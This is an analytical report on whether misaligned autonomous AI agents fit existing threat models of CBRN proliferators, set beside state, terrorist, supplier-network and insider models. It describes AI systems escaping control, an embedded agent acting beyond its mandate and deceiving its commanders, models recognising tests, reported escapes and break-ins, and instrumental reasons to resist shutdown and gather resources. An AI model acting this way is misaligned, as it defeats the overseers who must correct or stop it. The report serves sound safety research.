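# Would misaligned autonomous AI systems fit existing models of weapons proliferators?

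## Background on proliferators, threat models and misaligned AI

Weapons proliferation is the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons to actors that did not have them. A proliferator is an actor that tries to acquire such weapons or helps others acquire them. Governments and their advisers plan against proliferators using threat models, which are structured accounts of who might cause harm, why, how and against which defences. The actors in these models have been human, such as states, terrorist groups, supplier networks and employees with the necessary access.

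Researchers in AI safety, which studies how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it, describe another possible proliferator. Some AI systems now plan and act over many steps with little human direction, and such a system might pursue aims that nobody meant it to have. If one began to gather money and computing power for those aims, might it also seek CBRN weapons, and would a threat model written for people still describe it correctly?

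Security analysts have only recently considered whether AI systems fit their models of adversaries. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) tried to profile an AI system as an intelligence analyst would profile a hostile group. They had difficulty with the standard tools, which are designed for adversaries with human motives, human speed and the limits of human minds and organisations. They argue that an autonomous AI agent breaks all of these assumptions. However, they studied detection, mostly through digital traces, and weapons are physical objects, so some of the assumptions may still hold for proliferation. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) describes a similar "blind spot" in American defence planning, which covers state and non-state human actors but not a powerful AI system that directs itself.

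### Threat and risk as formulas

Much of the vocabulary of threat analysis fits into two short formulas. Both appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a study from the think tank that veterans of the Manhattan Project founded in 1945. The simpler one is:

Threat = Intent × Capability

Capability is what an actor is able to do, given its skills, money, materials and organisation, and intent is what it chooses to do, given its motives and objectives. Threat is the product of the two, so if either is zero, there is no threat. A rich country with a large nuclear industry but no desire for a bomb poses little threat of proliferation, as does a small sect that wants a bomb but has no means of getting one.

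Specialists in weapons proliferation put great weight on the first factor. Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, point out that information relevant to biological weapons has become steadily easier to find over three decades, yet few non-state groups have moved from interest to action. Most who want to do harm can use conventional means, which are easier to acquire and control. Bajema and Zarka therefore want any assessment to link a particular actor's intent to a specific type of weapon and a concrete objective. It is hard to see how an analyst would meet this standard for an AI system whose aims nobody has identified.

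The other formula places threat in a wider setting:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat covers the actors, intentions and capabilities that could lead to harm. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that allow a threat to cause harm, whether in equipment, institutions, laws or the way people work with machines. Consequence is the harm that results, including casualties, military escalation and lasting damage to institutions. American intelligence and homeland security agencies use versions of this three-part formula, partly because they can use it to see where to intervene. For example, Cold War hotlines reduced vulnerability to misunderstanding, and arms treaties limited the possible consequences by capping arsenals. The Federation of American Scientists treats the formula as a rule of thumb because the factors influence one another.

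One of the think tank's examples is an infectious disease that mass vaccination has pushed back. The virus still exists, but vaccination lowered both the population's vulnerability and the effective threat. Since a virus has no intent, the risk formula, read loosely, can cover a source of harm that has no motives, but the threat formula cannot. A misaligned AI system is hard to class with either the virus or the terrorist, because it may choose actions in pursuit of a goal, as a person does, without having anything an analyst would recognise as a grievance or an ideology.

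AI also makes it harder to separate threats from vulnerabilities. With a human adversary, the threat usually comes from outside and the vulnerability is the defender's. But if a company supervises a powerful AI system badly and loses control of it, the company's own vulnerability has created the threat.

### Misalignment, AI agents and loss of control

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over many steps with little human direction. For example, an agent told to arrange a trip compares flights, fills in the forms and pays, whereas a simple chatbot answers a question about flights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) surveys the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It includes using many tools, delegating tasks and pursuing goals despite obstacles among these "agentic" capabilities.

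A misaligned system is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. No one has to build it that way on purpose. Developers train modern AI systems on examples and feedback, and they cannot fully predict what behaviour will come out. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways in which things go wrong:

- In goal misspecification, the goal that developers set is a poor stand-in for the one they had in mind. In one experiment, human feedback on an AI system's answers made the system better at convincing people that it was right, and no better at being right.
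- In goal misgeneralisation, the system draws the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

These failures are mundane and far removed from an AI system that seeks weapons. The two are linked by the idea of an instrumental goal, which is something sought because it helps with other goals. Most people who apply for a passport, for example, want it for what it lets them do, such as visit a sister abroad or take a job in another country. Money, computing power and continued operation could be similarly useful to AI systems with very different aims, so some researchers expect many such systems to seek them. Critics dispute how far the laboratory evidence supports this.

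Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily correct or stop it. Published definitions differ in how severe the situation must be. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *Q&A* (2026), from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), requires less, namely that a model departs from its authorised limits so far that its operator can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes. Bollinger and colleagues treat loss of control as a matter of degree, ranging from a chatbot that gets round a safety rule to a system that resists shutdown and gathers resources across the world.

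For proliferation, the middle of that range probably matters as much as the far end, because an agent that people eventually bring back under control could still go uncorrected for long enough to do damage.

Bollinger and colleagues describe two scenarios for misaligned AI, only one of which involves escape. An escaped agent runs outside its developer's or operator's control and gathers its own resources. An embedded agent is deployed and authorised by an institution but acts beyond what the institution intended. For example, a logistics system at a defence ministry might start to make purchasing decisions its commanders never wanted, and give plausible reasons when they ask. They think AI systems in mid-2026 already had the capabilities an embedded agent needs, but not all of those an escaped agent needs.

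Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a severe loss of control. The system must have the capabilities to undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must have deployed it where it has, or can gain, the access to do harm. These conditions resemble the analysts' formulas. Both include capability, and the deployment environment largely plays the role of vulnerability. The main difference is that propensity replaces intent.

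That substitution helps because researchers can study a propensity, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way, in a system's outputs without deciding whether the system "wants" anything. Bollinger and colleagues likewise disclaim any theory of machine intentions, and call an AI system a "threat actor" because the term gives analysts a structured vocabulary. But analysts also lose the evidence they use to infer a human group's intent, such as its ideology, statements and past. They have to infer a model's propensity largely from tests, and leading models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it used to be.

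### Three roles for AI in proliferation debates

Writers often link AI and proliferation in different ways. They may treat AI as the item that spreads, as an aid to a human proliferator, or as the proliferator itself.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the best-known work on AI as the item that spreads. Its authors are the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes a strategy with three parts. The first is deterrence, in which rival states use the threat of sabotage to keep each other from making a bid for AI dominance. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The second is competitiveness, in which states use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces. The third, nonproliferation, borrows directly from weapons control.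 States would treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences, owners would report resales, and inspectors would check that the chips were where the records placed them. The chips could also report their own location. Developers would guard model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, as governments guard sensitive weapons information. AI companies would also build in safeguards to detect and block malicious use.

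Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium for two reasons. The computing power used for a model closely tracks its ability, with a correlation of more than 95% with scores on standard tests, and chips are physical, so officials can count them. The comparison is weaker for model weights, which are computer files and can be copied. The proliferators in this part of the strategy are people, in terrorist groups and small pariah states, who seek to obtain AI.

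Weapons specialists have given more attention to AI as an aid to human proliferators. Bajema and Zarka studied this for a year for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, using interviews, a survey of experts and a workshop. They distinguish "uplift", which brings novices up to a level they could not otherwise reach, from "raising the ceiling", which makes skilled and well-funded programmes even better. Their experts expected capable states to gain the most. For everyone else, scarce materials, specialised equipment and hands-on skill remained serious barriers. In September 2025 they concluded that the change was evolutionary rather than revolutionary, but AI systems have improved a great deal since. Bengio and colleagues record that, even during 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop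 biological weapons.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) treats AI's role in proliferation by humans as a race between technologies that help a secret nuclear programme and technologies that help others detect it. Its simulated futures range from one in which AI progress levels off to one in which AI removes key constraints on proliferation. If the enabling technologies advance quickly while detection improves in steps, outsiders become increasingly uncertain about who is building what.

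The question of whether misaligned AI fits existing models of proliferators concerns only AI as the proliferator itself. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI systems beside states and terrorists as threats to national security. They sketch a scenario in which one person releases an AI system that then uses biological weapons to disable human resistance. They present this as a simplified baseline, and it assumes a lot, including capable robots and a system that already has the motive and the means.

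How much attention AI systems deserve as possible proliferators depends partly on what one expects of AI in general. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes people who think AI is overhyped, people who see it as a powerful but "normal" technology, and people who expect increasingly autonomous systems that may escape control. In the "normal technology" view, human actors remain the main source of threat, and AI extends their reach. Only the third view treats the AI system itself as the actor. The think tank advises policymakers to first ask whether the actor a proposal addresses is a human, a combination of humans and AI, or an AI system.

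An AI system's role in a concrete case depends on who the principal is, meaning the actor whose goals the operation serves. If a terrorist group has an AI agent do most of its planning, the group is still the principal and the agent is an aid. If an AI agent pursuing its own aims pays a firm that does not know what the work is for, the agent is the principal and the firm is an intermediary. Bollinger and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between malicious use, where a human directs the system, and loss of control, where no human does.

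In some cases, it will be unclear whether the principal is a human or the AI. ChaosGPT was an AI agent that someone instructed to cause harm, and it achieved nothing. If a far more capable successor were given the same instruction, the person who gave it would be the principal on the first day. A month later, if the agent could no longer be recalled and was following plans that person had never seen, it would be much less clear who the principal was.

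The distinction matters in practice because a control designed for one role may be useless for another. For example, keeping chips from a terrorist group does nothing about a misaligned system that already runs on a licensed company's chips.

### The state of the evidence

The idea of an AI system as a proliferator appears to be hypothetical so far, since there is no publicly confirmed case of one seeking CBRN weapons for its own purposes. Axios' September 2026 overview, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, still described a rogue AI developing such weapons as something that could happen "in theory". The closest real events involve hacking. In July, ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) covered a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI models that had left a test environment. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May*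 (2026) reports at least four further incidents.

In February 2026, before the July disclosure, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet cause a severe loss of control, meaning one from which recovery is extremely costly or impossible. The hacking incidents do not refute that judgement, but they do show that a system can act well outside its instructions without causing a loss of control that severe. Experts still disagree widely about how likely a severe loss of control is, and some think it implausible.

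Direct evidence is scarce even on humans who use AI to pursue weapons, which is the better-studied case. Bajema and Zarka found few historical cases and little data, so they relied on expert judgement. For AI systems acting on their own account, analysts have laboratory experiments, a handful of incidents of another kind, and analogies with human proliferators. Bengio and colleagues list the lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in knowledge about loss of control.

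## How existing models describe states, terrorists, supplier networks and insiders

Comparing a misaligned AI system with human proliferators requires specifying the kind of proliferator. Analysts work with at least four kinds: a state that wants its own weapon, a terrorist group, a network that sells to others, and an insider who works where sensitive materials or knowledge are kept. For each, they generally ask who makes the decisions, what the actor wants and already has, what limits it, what could expose it, and what could stop it. Scholars have written far more about states and nuclear weapons than about other actors or weapons, so the evidence behind the four models is uneven.

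### States

In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, Sagan (1996) compared three explanations, based on security, domestic politics and norms. According to the security model, states build nuclear weapons when they face a serious military threat that they cannot meet in any other way. Most American policymakers and scholars of international relations held this view in the mid-1990s, and Sagan called their consensus "dangerously inadequate".

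The security model comes from neorealism, a theory in which no authority stands above states, so each has to look after its own safety. If a rival gets the bomb, a strong state builds one too, while a weak state looks for an ally with nuclear weapons, though it can never be sure that the ally would risk retaliation on its behalf. In this model, each new nuclear state can prompt a rival to follow, as the Soviet Union followed the United States, India followed China, and Pakistan followed India. The model also explains why a state that faces no threats would choose not to build the bomb. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) quotes Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats."

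The security model treats a state as if it were one person weighing dangers, while the domestic politics model explains its decisions by the interests of people inside it. The groups that recur in the histories are the nuclear energy establishment, parts of the armed forces, and politicians whose party or voters favour a bomb. Scientists may push for a weapon because the work is exciting and keeps money and prestige flowing to their laboratories. They find sponsors in the military, and together they play up foreign threats to win over the rest of the government. The threats may be real, but in this model these people would want the weapon without them.

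Sagan's main example is India. China tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, two years after fighting a war with India. If security had driven India's decision, one would expect either a crash programme or a serious search for a nuclear ally, but India pursued neither. Its officials argued for a decade. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed a bomb, partly because of the cost. Homi Bhabha, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission, lobbied for one using a very low cost estimate that left out the reactors. When Indira Gandhi approved a test in 1974, she consulted a small circle of advisers and nuclear scientists. The defence minister reportedly learned of the final decision ten days before the explosion, and the foreign minister had 48 hours' notice. Gandhi's government was deeply unpopular, and public support for her rose by a third in the month after the test. Sagan concedes that none of this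 proves she acted for domestic reasons, because she never explained her decision, but deciding this way would be odd if national defence were the main concern.

South Africa's programme also looks different when domestic politics are considered. President F. W. de Klerk said that the country had built its six weapons to deter Soviet expansion, especially after Cuban troops arrived in Angola in 1975, and had given them up as the Cold War ended. But South African scientists had begun preliminary research in 1971, and de Klerk asked for a report on dismantling the weapons in September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell. His government later burned the programme's records, which Sagan takes as a strong sign that it feared leaving the weapons to a government led by the African National Congress.

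The norms model concerns what leaders think a proper modern state should have. Sagan compares nuclear weapons with national airlines. Royal Nepal Airlines existed because leaders believed that a modern state should have an airline, not because it was a cheap way to travel or because a lobby demanded it. Nuclear weapons can be a similar symbol. Renouncing them can also become one if powerful states promote that norm and others come to accept it.

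*Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* disputes that these are three separate explanations, arguing from a comparison of cases that security concerns underlie the political and normative pressures. The dispute matters in practice because each explanation suggests a different remedy. If insecurity drives proliferation, an American promise to defend an ally with nuclear weapons should help. If norms matter more, the same promise may do harm, since it emphasises how useful nuclear weapons are. Under the domestic politics model, outsiders can do less, but they can strengthen opponents of the bomb, for example by publicising its real costs or offering weapons scientists other work.

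Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, approached the problem with statistics. They built a data set that follows countries through three stages on the way to a weapon. PNNL, a US government laboratory that later used their data, lists the categories as not interested, exploring, pursuing and acquiring. Singh and Way analysed the data partly with hazard models, which medical researchers also use to study how long patients survive. In its simplest form, the hazard is a conditional probability:

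h(t) = P(a country takes the step in year t, given that it has not taken it before)

The analyst then estimates how this probability changes with features of the country. Singh and Way also used multinomial logit, a method for estimating which of several categories a case falls into. They found strong associations with the level of economic development, the external threat environment, the lack of a security guarantee from a great power, and low integration in the world economy. The links with threats and missing guarantees fit the security model. The link with low economic integration fits an account of domestic politics in which banks and exporters, who need foreign markets, oppose costly nuclear programmes. Sagan credits coalitions of this kind with ending the nuclear competition between Argentina and Brazil.

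These correlations are less reliable than they look. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, object that it is hard to date the start and end of a programme, and that researchers rarely check whether different dates would change their results. The statistics also leave out prestige and bureaucratic power, which are central to two of Sagan's three models. The political scientist Mark Bell later tested the variables that such studies use, partly by fitting models to some cases and checking them against others. Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, report that he found no variable that consistently explained or predicted proliferation. There are also more proposed explanations for proliferation than there are cases of it. Solingen and Malnight agree with much of Bell's criticism, and add that a threat affects policy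 only after a country's leaders have interpreted it.

Nobody has a formula that predicts which states will seek nuclear weapons, even though scholars have studied states for decades. This is a reason to be modest about extending the model to a new kind of actor. Social factors still seem to matter. When PNNL compared its models with Singh and Way's record of past proliferation, models that included social factors predicted better than those with technical factors alone.

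There is less disagreement about the other parts of the model. States have territory, taxes, industry and scientists. Sagan cites an estimate from the mid-1990s that about thirty countries could have built nuclear weapons in a crash programme. Most of them never did. Cost is one reason. In 1974 Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's prime minister, said that his country would not risk its economic future on a nuclear programme if its conventional forces were adequate. The possible reaction of rivals is another. Sobek, Foster and Robison argue that when a state starts a programme, other states expect the balance of power to change, which gives them a reason to attack before the weapon is ready. Their comparison of programmes and military conflicts across countries supported this. A state that wants a bomb for safety may therefore be less safe for some years. It also has to build facilities that outsiders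 may see.

### Terrorist groups

Analysts of terrorism usually add opportunity to the basic threat formula of intent and capability. Opportunity means circumstances that help a group act, such as weak policing or access to a supplier. A group with a motive and some skill may still fail if the police watch it closely.

The category of "non-state actors" in Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* includes individuals, terrorist networks, criminal organisations and other malicious groups. Very few of them have run a serious weapons programme, so much of what analysts believe about such programmes rests on one unusual case, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Published estimates of the chance of nuclear terrorism differ widely.

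Members of Aum released a nerve gas in Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The subway attack alone killed 14 people, including a victim who died in 2020, and injured thousands. Investigators concentrated on the chemical weapons because those had caused the casualties, and were less interested in the cult's failed biological programme. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) filled in much of the missing history. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the project for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. His team interviewed and corresponded with former cult leaders, some of them on death row.

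Aum began as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's project, describes how Aum's founder, Shoko Asahara, gradually changed his teaching. He first said that his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. Defeat in a 1990 parliamentary election seems to have prompted the final change. Aum had spent millions of dollars on its campaign and won hardly any votes.

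The intent therefore developed over years, in public sermons and after public humiliations, and was not well hidden. The group became more violent as the intent developed. In 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret. The next year members killed the dead man's friend, who wanted to leave the group, and later a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Each crime made the next one easier and tied the killers to the group, since anyone who left could face prosecution.

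Asahara gave the orders, and about a dozen people in his inner circle carried out the crimes. Ordinary members staffed the weapons facilities, probably often without knowing what the facilities were for. In this report's terms, Asahara was the principal and many of his followers were closer to intermediaries.

Few terrorist groups have had resources comparable to Aum Shinrikyo's. By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan, and EBSCO's *Aum Shinrikyo (religious movement)* puts its peak membership at around 50,000, mainly in Japan and Russia. It controlled about two dozen properties in Japan, had offices in three other countries, and bought land in Australia and a surplus military helicopter from the former Soviet Union. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on its weapons programmes. The head of its biological programme had studied at doctoral level in a related field, and another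 senior member was a medical doctor.

The biological programme nevertheless appears to have harmed nobody. Bleek attributes this to a mixture of real difficulty and bungling, and specialists still dispute how much hands-on skill matters in general. The cult's organisational failures are clearer. It had a short attention span and tended to skip over technical problems. It seems to have revived the programme in 1992 more because of Asahara's whims than because of any outside event. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), the hierarchy let a leader whom nobody contradicted start large projects quickly, but it also led his subordinates to embellish their progress. Asahara eventually blamed the repeated failures on the Americans, who he thought had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

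After failing, the cult's members tried again, changed their methods, and pursued chemical weapons alongside the biological ones. Bleek concludes that a failed attack may be an early warning of a successful one.

The police missed or mishandled many of the warnings about Aum. In 1993 residents complained about a foul smell near one of the cult's buildings. Officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Kakimi, who oversaw the investigation as head of the National Police Agency's criminal affairs bureau, uses police records to describe later events in *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* (2025). After the Matsumoto attack, the local police suspected an innocent resident. By early August 1994 investigators knew that one of the casualties was a judge hearing a civil case about Aum, and that an affiliate of the cult had bought suspicious chemicals.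 On 16 November, a police laboratory confirmed traces of sarin in soil from near an Aum facility.

The police did not raid the facility for another four months. They worried about their officers' safety and needed protective clothing from the Defense Agency. Jurisdiction was also a problem. Only three prefectural forces had cases against Aum, and the national police agency wanted to use Tokyo's investigators, who had none. Tokyo got a case in February 1995, when cult members kidnapped a man there, who died. The police set the raid for 22 March, and the cult attacked the subway on the 20th, apparently as a diversion. Six of its followers were serving in the Tokyo police, so someone may have tipped off the cult.

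Aum's behaviour in 1990 suggests that law enforcement could affect the cult, even though its leader wanted to bring on the end of the world. That autumn, police arrested three of its leaders for fraud in buying land, without knowing that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the site. The leaders took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming, and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. The biological programme did not resume until 1992. CNAS calls the policing "remarkably lax" but still credits it with disrupting the programmes.

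Generalising from a case as unusual as Aum is risky, as Bleek himself says. Most extremist groups never come close to what Aum did, and analysts cannot easily tell in advance which ones will. CNAS (2011) quotes the columnist David Ignatius, who compared the problem to Russian roulette, with most chambers empty and a few loaded.

### Supplier networks

People in a supplier network may have no wish to use a weapon themselves, but they sell materials, equipment or knowledge to somebody who does. The seller provides the capability that the buyer lacks, so each may look fairly harmless until the sale.

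The standard case of a supplier network is the one run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to a European uranium enrichment consortium. He returned to Pakistan with sensitive designs and became head of a laboratory central to the country's nuclear weapons programme. From the 1980s, he and his associates sold enrichment technology to foreign customers including Iran, Libya and North Korea.

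It's still not entirely clear who the principal was. Khan took sole responsibility on television in 2004, and Pakistan's government maintained that he had acted without its authority, but many outside analysts find it hard to believe that nobody in the army or government knew. His motives were probably mixed. Money and prestige both played a part, and he seems to have resented a few powers for keeping the technology to themselves. Analysts could describe how the network worked without settling these questions, because the customers, goods and payments were easier to establish than anybody's reasons.

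The network relied on engineers and traders in several countries. Some had known Khan for decades and understood the business, but others may not have. A factory in Malaysia made parts for Libya's programme, and its owners said they had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. If so, the factory was an unwitting intermediary.

In *Proliferation Rings* (2004), Chaim Braun and Christopher Chyba used the Khan case to argue that proliferation was changing. Nonproliferation policy had mostly addressed what they call first-tier proliferation, in which a country gets technology it lacks from advanced states or their companies. They saw a second tier developing, in which states outside this group of suppliers trade with one another, each providing what the other's programme is missing. Their main example was the trade between Pakistan, which had enrichment technology, and North Korea,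 which had missiles. If these "rings" matured, their members would depend less and less on the traditional suppliers, and those suppliers' export controls would become much less effective.

Unlike the security model of states, the supplier-network model focuses mainly on who has something to sell and how buyers find them. A network is limited by its need for customers who can pay and partners who keep quiet. Adding partners increases its capacity, but also the number of people who can talk. Intelligence agencies had followed parts of Khan's business for years before officials stopped a ship carrying equipment to Libya in October 2003. Libya, one of the network's customers, then renounced its weapons programmes and gave inspectors a great deal of information about its suppliers.

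Governments try to stop supplier networks with export licences, cargo seizures, prosecutions and customer screening, in which suppliers check who is buying a sensitive item and for what use. All of these measures need a seller or buyer whom officials can identify and reach. They also need governments that are willing to act, and Khan's case suggests they may not be. Pakistan's president pardoned him, and he spent about five years under house arrest.

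### Insiders

The insider model begins with a person's job. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, sets out the standard version in *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020). An insider is somebody with authorised access to nuclear facilities, materials or sensitive information who could commit a malicious act or help others to do so. Three attributes set insiders apart from outsiders:

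- Access is what the job lets a person reach, whether a building, a computer system or a set of documents.
- Authority is the power to approve tasks or give instructions that colleagues will follow.
- Knowledge covers the facility, its routines and its security arrangements.

People at a facility differ in how much access and authority they have. A cleaner may have wide access but almost no authority, while a director may give orders about materials she never sees. The agency therefore asks facilities to think about roles as well as individuals.

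It distinguishes passive insiders, who only supply information, from active ones, who take part in the act. It also includes unwitting insiders, whom someone else exploits without their knowledge. The motives it lists include money, ideology, revenge, ego and coercion, such as a threat to the person's family. But most of the protective measures, such as requiring two people for a task, work the same way whatever the insider's motive.

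Insiders need few resources of their own, because the employer has already bought the equipment, obtained the licences and trained the staff. The job is also their main limit, because most employees can reach only part of a facility, and colleagues may notice if they start working odd hours or asking about things outside their duties. Records can also expose them, for example when a stock count does not match the books. Employers respond by vetting staff, dividing sensitive tasks and checking inventories. An insider who is caught stands to lose their career and probably their freedom.

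The four models overlap in real cases. Khan was an insider in the Netherlands before he worked for a state programme and then ran a supplier network. The Aum followers in the Tokyo police were insiders who belonged to a terrorist group. Qi Haotian, replying to Chan, warns against treating states and non-state actors as separate, because technology, companies and skilled people move between them.

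### Assumptions that the four models share

The models disagree about motives, resources and remedies, but they all describe people. Several assumptions follow from this so naturally that the literature seldom states them:

- The principal is human, so analysts have some evidence of motive to work with. Gandhi left no explanation for the 1974 test, yet Sagan could still look at her ministers, her critics and her poll ratings.
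- The actor has a location. A state has territory, a cult has buildings, a network has offices and an insider has a workplace. Some police force or inspector is responsible for each place, even if, as in Japan, the forces do not work together well.
- The actor has a limited lifespan. People age, retire and die, and their projects may change course as a result. Bhabha's successor at India's Atomic Energy Commission opposed nuclear explosives and halted the preparations for a test. After his own death in 1971, scientists who favoured a bomb began to lobby again.
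- The actor has associates, who can inform, defect, boast or make mistakes. A tip from an Aum follower reached the police in the case of the murdered lawyer, and a more determined investigation of it might have stopped the later killings.
- The actor needs staff. Asahara could not have run his programmes alone, and the Indian scientists had to win over the defence laboratories before they could prepare a test. Staff cost money, need supervision and may refuse.
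- The actor has something to lose. It may be an economy, a building, a reputation or a life. Japan executed Asahara and 12 of his followers in 2018, as recounted in ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*.

None of these assumptions holds equally well for all four types of actor. An insider may need no staff. States outlive their leaders, although each government has a limited time in office. The last assumption looks weakest for a group that expects the world to end, but even Aum dismantled its facilities when it feared a raid.

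The constraints on these actors also depend on one another. A group that needs staff has associates who can betray it, and the police can arrest its members because they live somewhere. An actor that escaped one constraint might therefore escape others, and a control that relies on several of them could fail all at once.

Much of policy relies on these models. Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening to penalize the actor afterwards, so it requires an actor with something to lose. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed. It depends less on what the actor fears, but the actor must still take the odds into account, and many of its measures are designed for a person at a gate or a named buyer on an order form.

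The table sets out the four models part by part.

| Part | States | Terrorist groups | Supplier networks | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Leaders, often under pressure from scientists, officers and parties | A leader or small inner circle | A central figure and partners, perhaps with official backing | One employee, or an outsider who recruits or coerces them |
| What they want | Security, domestic advantage or status | Mass harm for an ideological or religious end | Money, prestige or political influence | Money, revenge, ideology, ego or relief from a threat |
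| What they have | Territory, taxes, industry and scientists | Members, donations, property and some skilled followers | Technology, contacts and manufacturing partners | Access, authority and knowledge from the job |
| What limits them | Cost, rivals' reactions and domestic opponents | Lack of skill, poor organisation and fear of the police | Dependence on paying customers and discreet partners | The boundaries of the role |
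| What gives them away | Large facilities, purchases and political debate | Earlier crimes, complaints from neighbours and defectors | Shipments, payments, and partners or customers who talk | Unusual behaviour and records that do not match |
| What stops them | Security guarantees, domestic opposition, norms, sanctions or force | Surveillance, arrests and raids | Export controls, customer screening, seizures and prosecution | Vetting, divided duties, two-person rules and stock checks |

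## Whether an AI seeking resources would want weapons, and whether it could be deterred

The four models assume human motives, from national security to revenge, so anyone who treats an AI system as a possible proliferator has to identify a different motive. The usual candidate is an instrumental goal, which is something pursued because it helps achieve other goals. If money and computing power would help with almost any aim, a weapon might help too. This argument has two steps, from having goals to seeking resources and from seeking resources to seeking weapons. Philosophers and computer scientists have worked mostly on the first step.

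### From almost any goal to resources

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described "basic AI drives" in 2008, and in 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents will probably pursue things such as survival, keeping their present goals, better thinking, better technology and resources, because these would raise their chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of the case for survival, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A robot with the goal of fetching coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it has no fear of death. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that, in Atari games, staying alive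 helps both an agent that wants to finish the game and one that is only curious about it.

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to turn this intuition into a theorem. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in machine learning in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out their definition of power:

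Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect over time starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is an average over the different reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. A state therefore has high power if an agent starting there could do well at many different goals.

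Turner and colleagues proved that situations with more options give an agent at least as much power under most reward functions, and that the best policy usually keeps options open. "Most" refers to a count of the possible reward functions. For example, suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and later choose between two others. Shutdown comes first in only two of the six possible rankings of these three outcomes. If staying on led to 99 outcomes, shutdown would come first in one ranking out of a hundred.

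They also conjectured, but did not prove, that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else. This conjecture is the part of their work that matters for proliferation.

### Objections to the argument

Thorstad separates three claims that Bostrom's thesis does not distinguish. The first is that power would be useful for many goals, the second is that many agents will pursue it, and the third is that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad illustrates the difference between the first two with the example of money, which would help most people with most of their goals, yet few people rob banks, even when they could get away with it. The third claim is much stronger, and Thorstad argues that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments establish it. A proliferation analyst needs a claim stronger than the first but weaker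 than the third, since an agent could seek a weapon of mass destruction without seeking to rule the world. The analyst would still have to show that an agent would pursue power, not just that power would be useful to it.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), tests the thesis with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are assigned at random, so that Sia is no more likely to strongly desire one possible world than any other. If Sia then faces a single choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are, so it is as likely to prefer leaving a data centre alone as to prefer seizing it.

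Gallow does find some biases when Sia has more options or faces a series of choices. Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance, keep its present desires, or lead to more choices later. It leans towards leaving less to chance because the value of a gamble is an average over its outcomes, and averages tend to be middling, so an act with one certain outcome is more likely to be either the best or the worst available. In Gallow's example with three acts, Sia's probabilities of choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%, while an unbiased agent would choose each a third of the time.

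He finds no general bias towards resources or survival. Having more choices later can even conflict with survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe exit now or play repeated rounds of Russian roulette. Playing offers more choices later, so a Sia with random desires leans towards playing.

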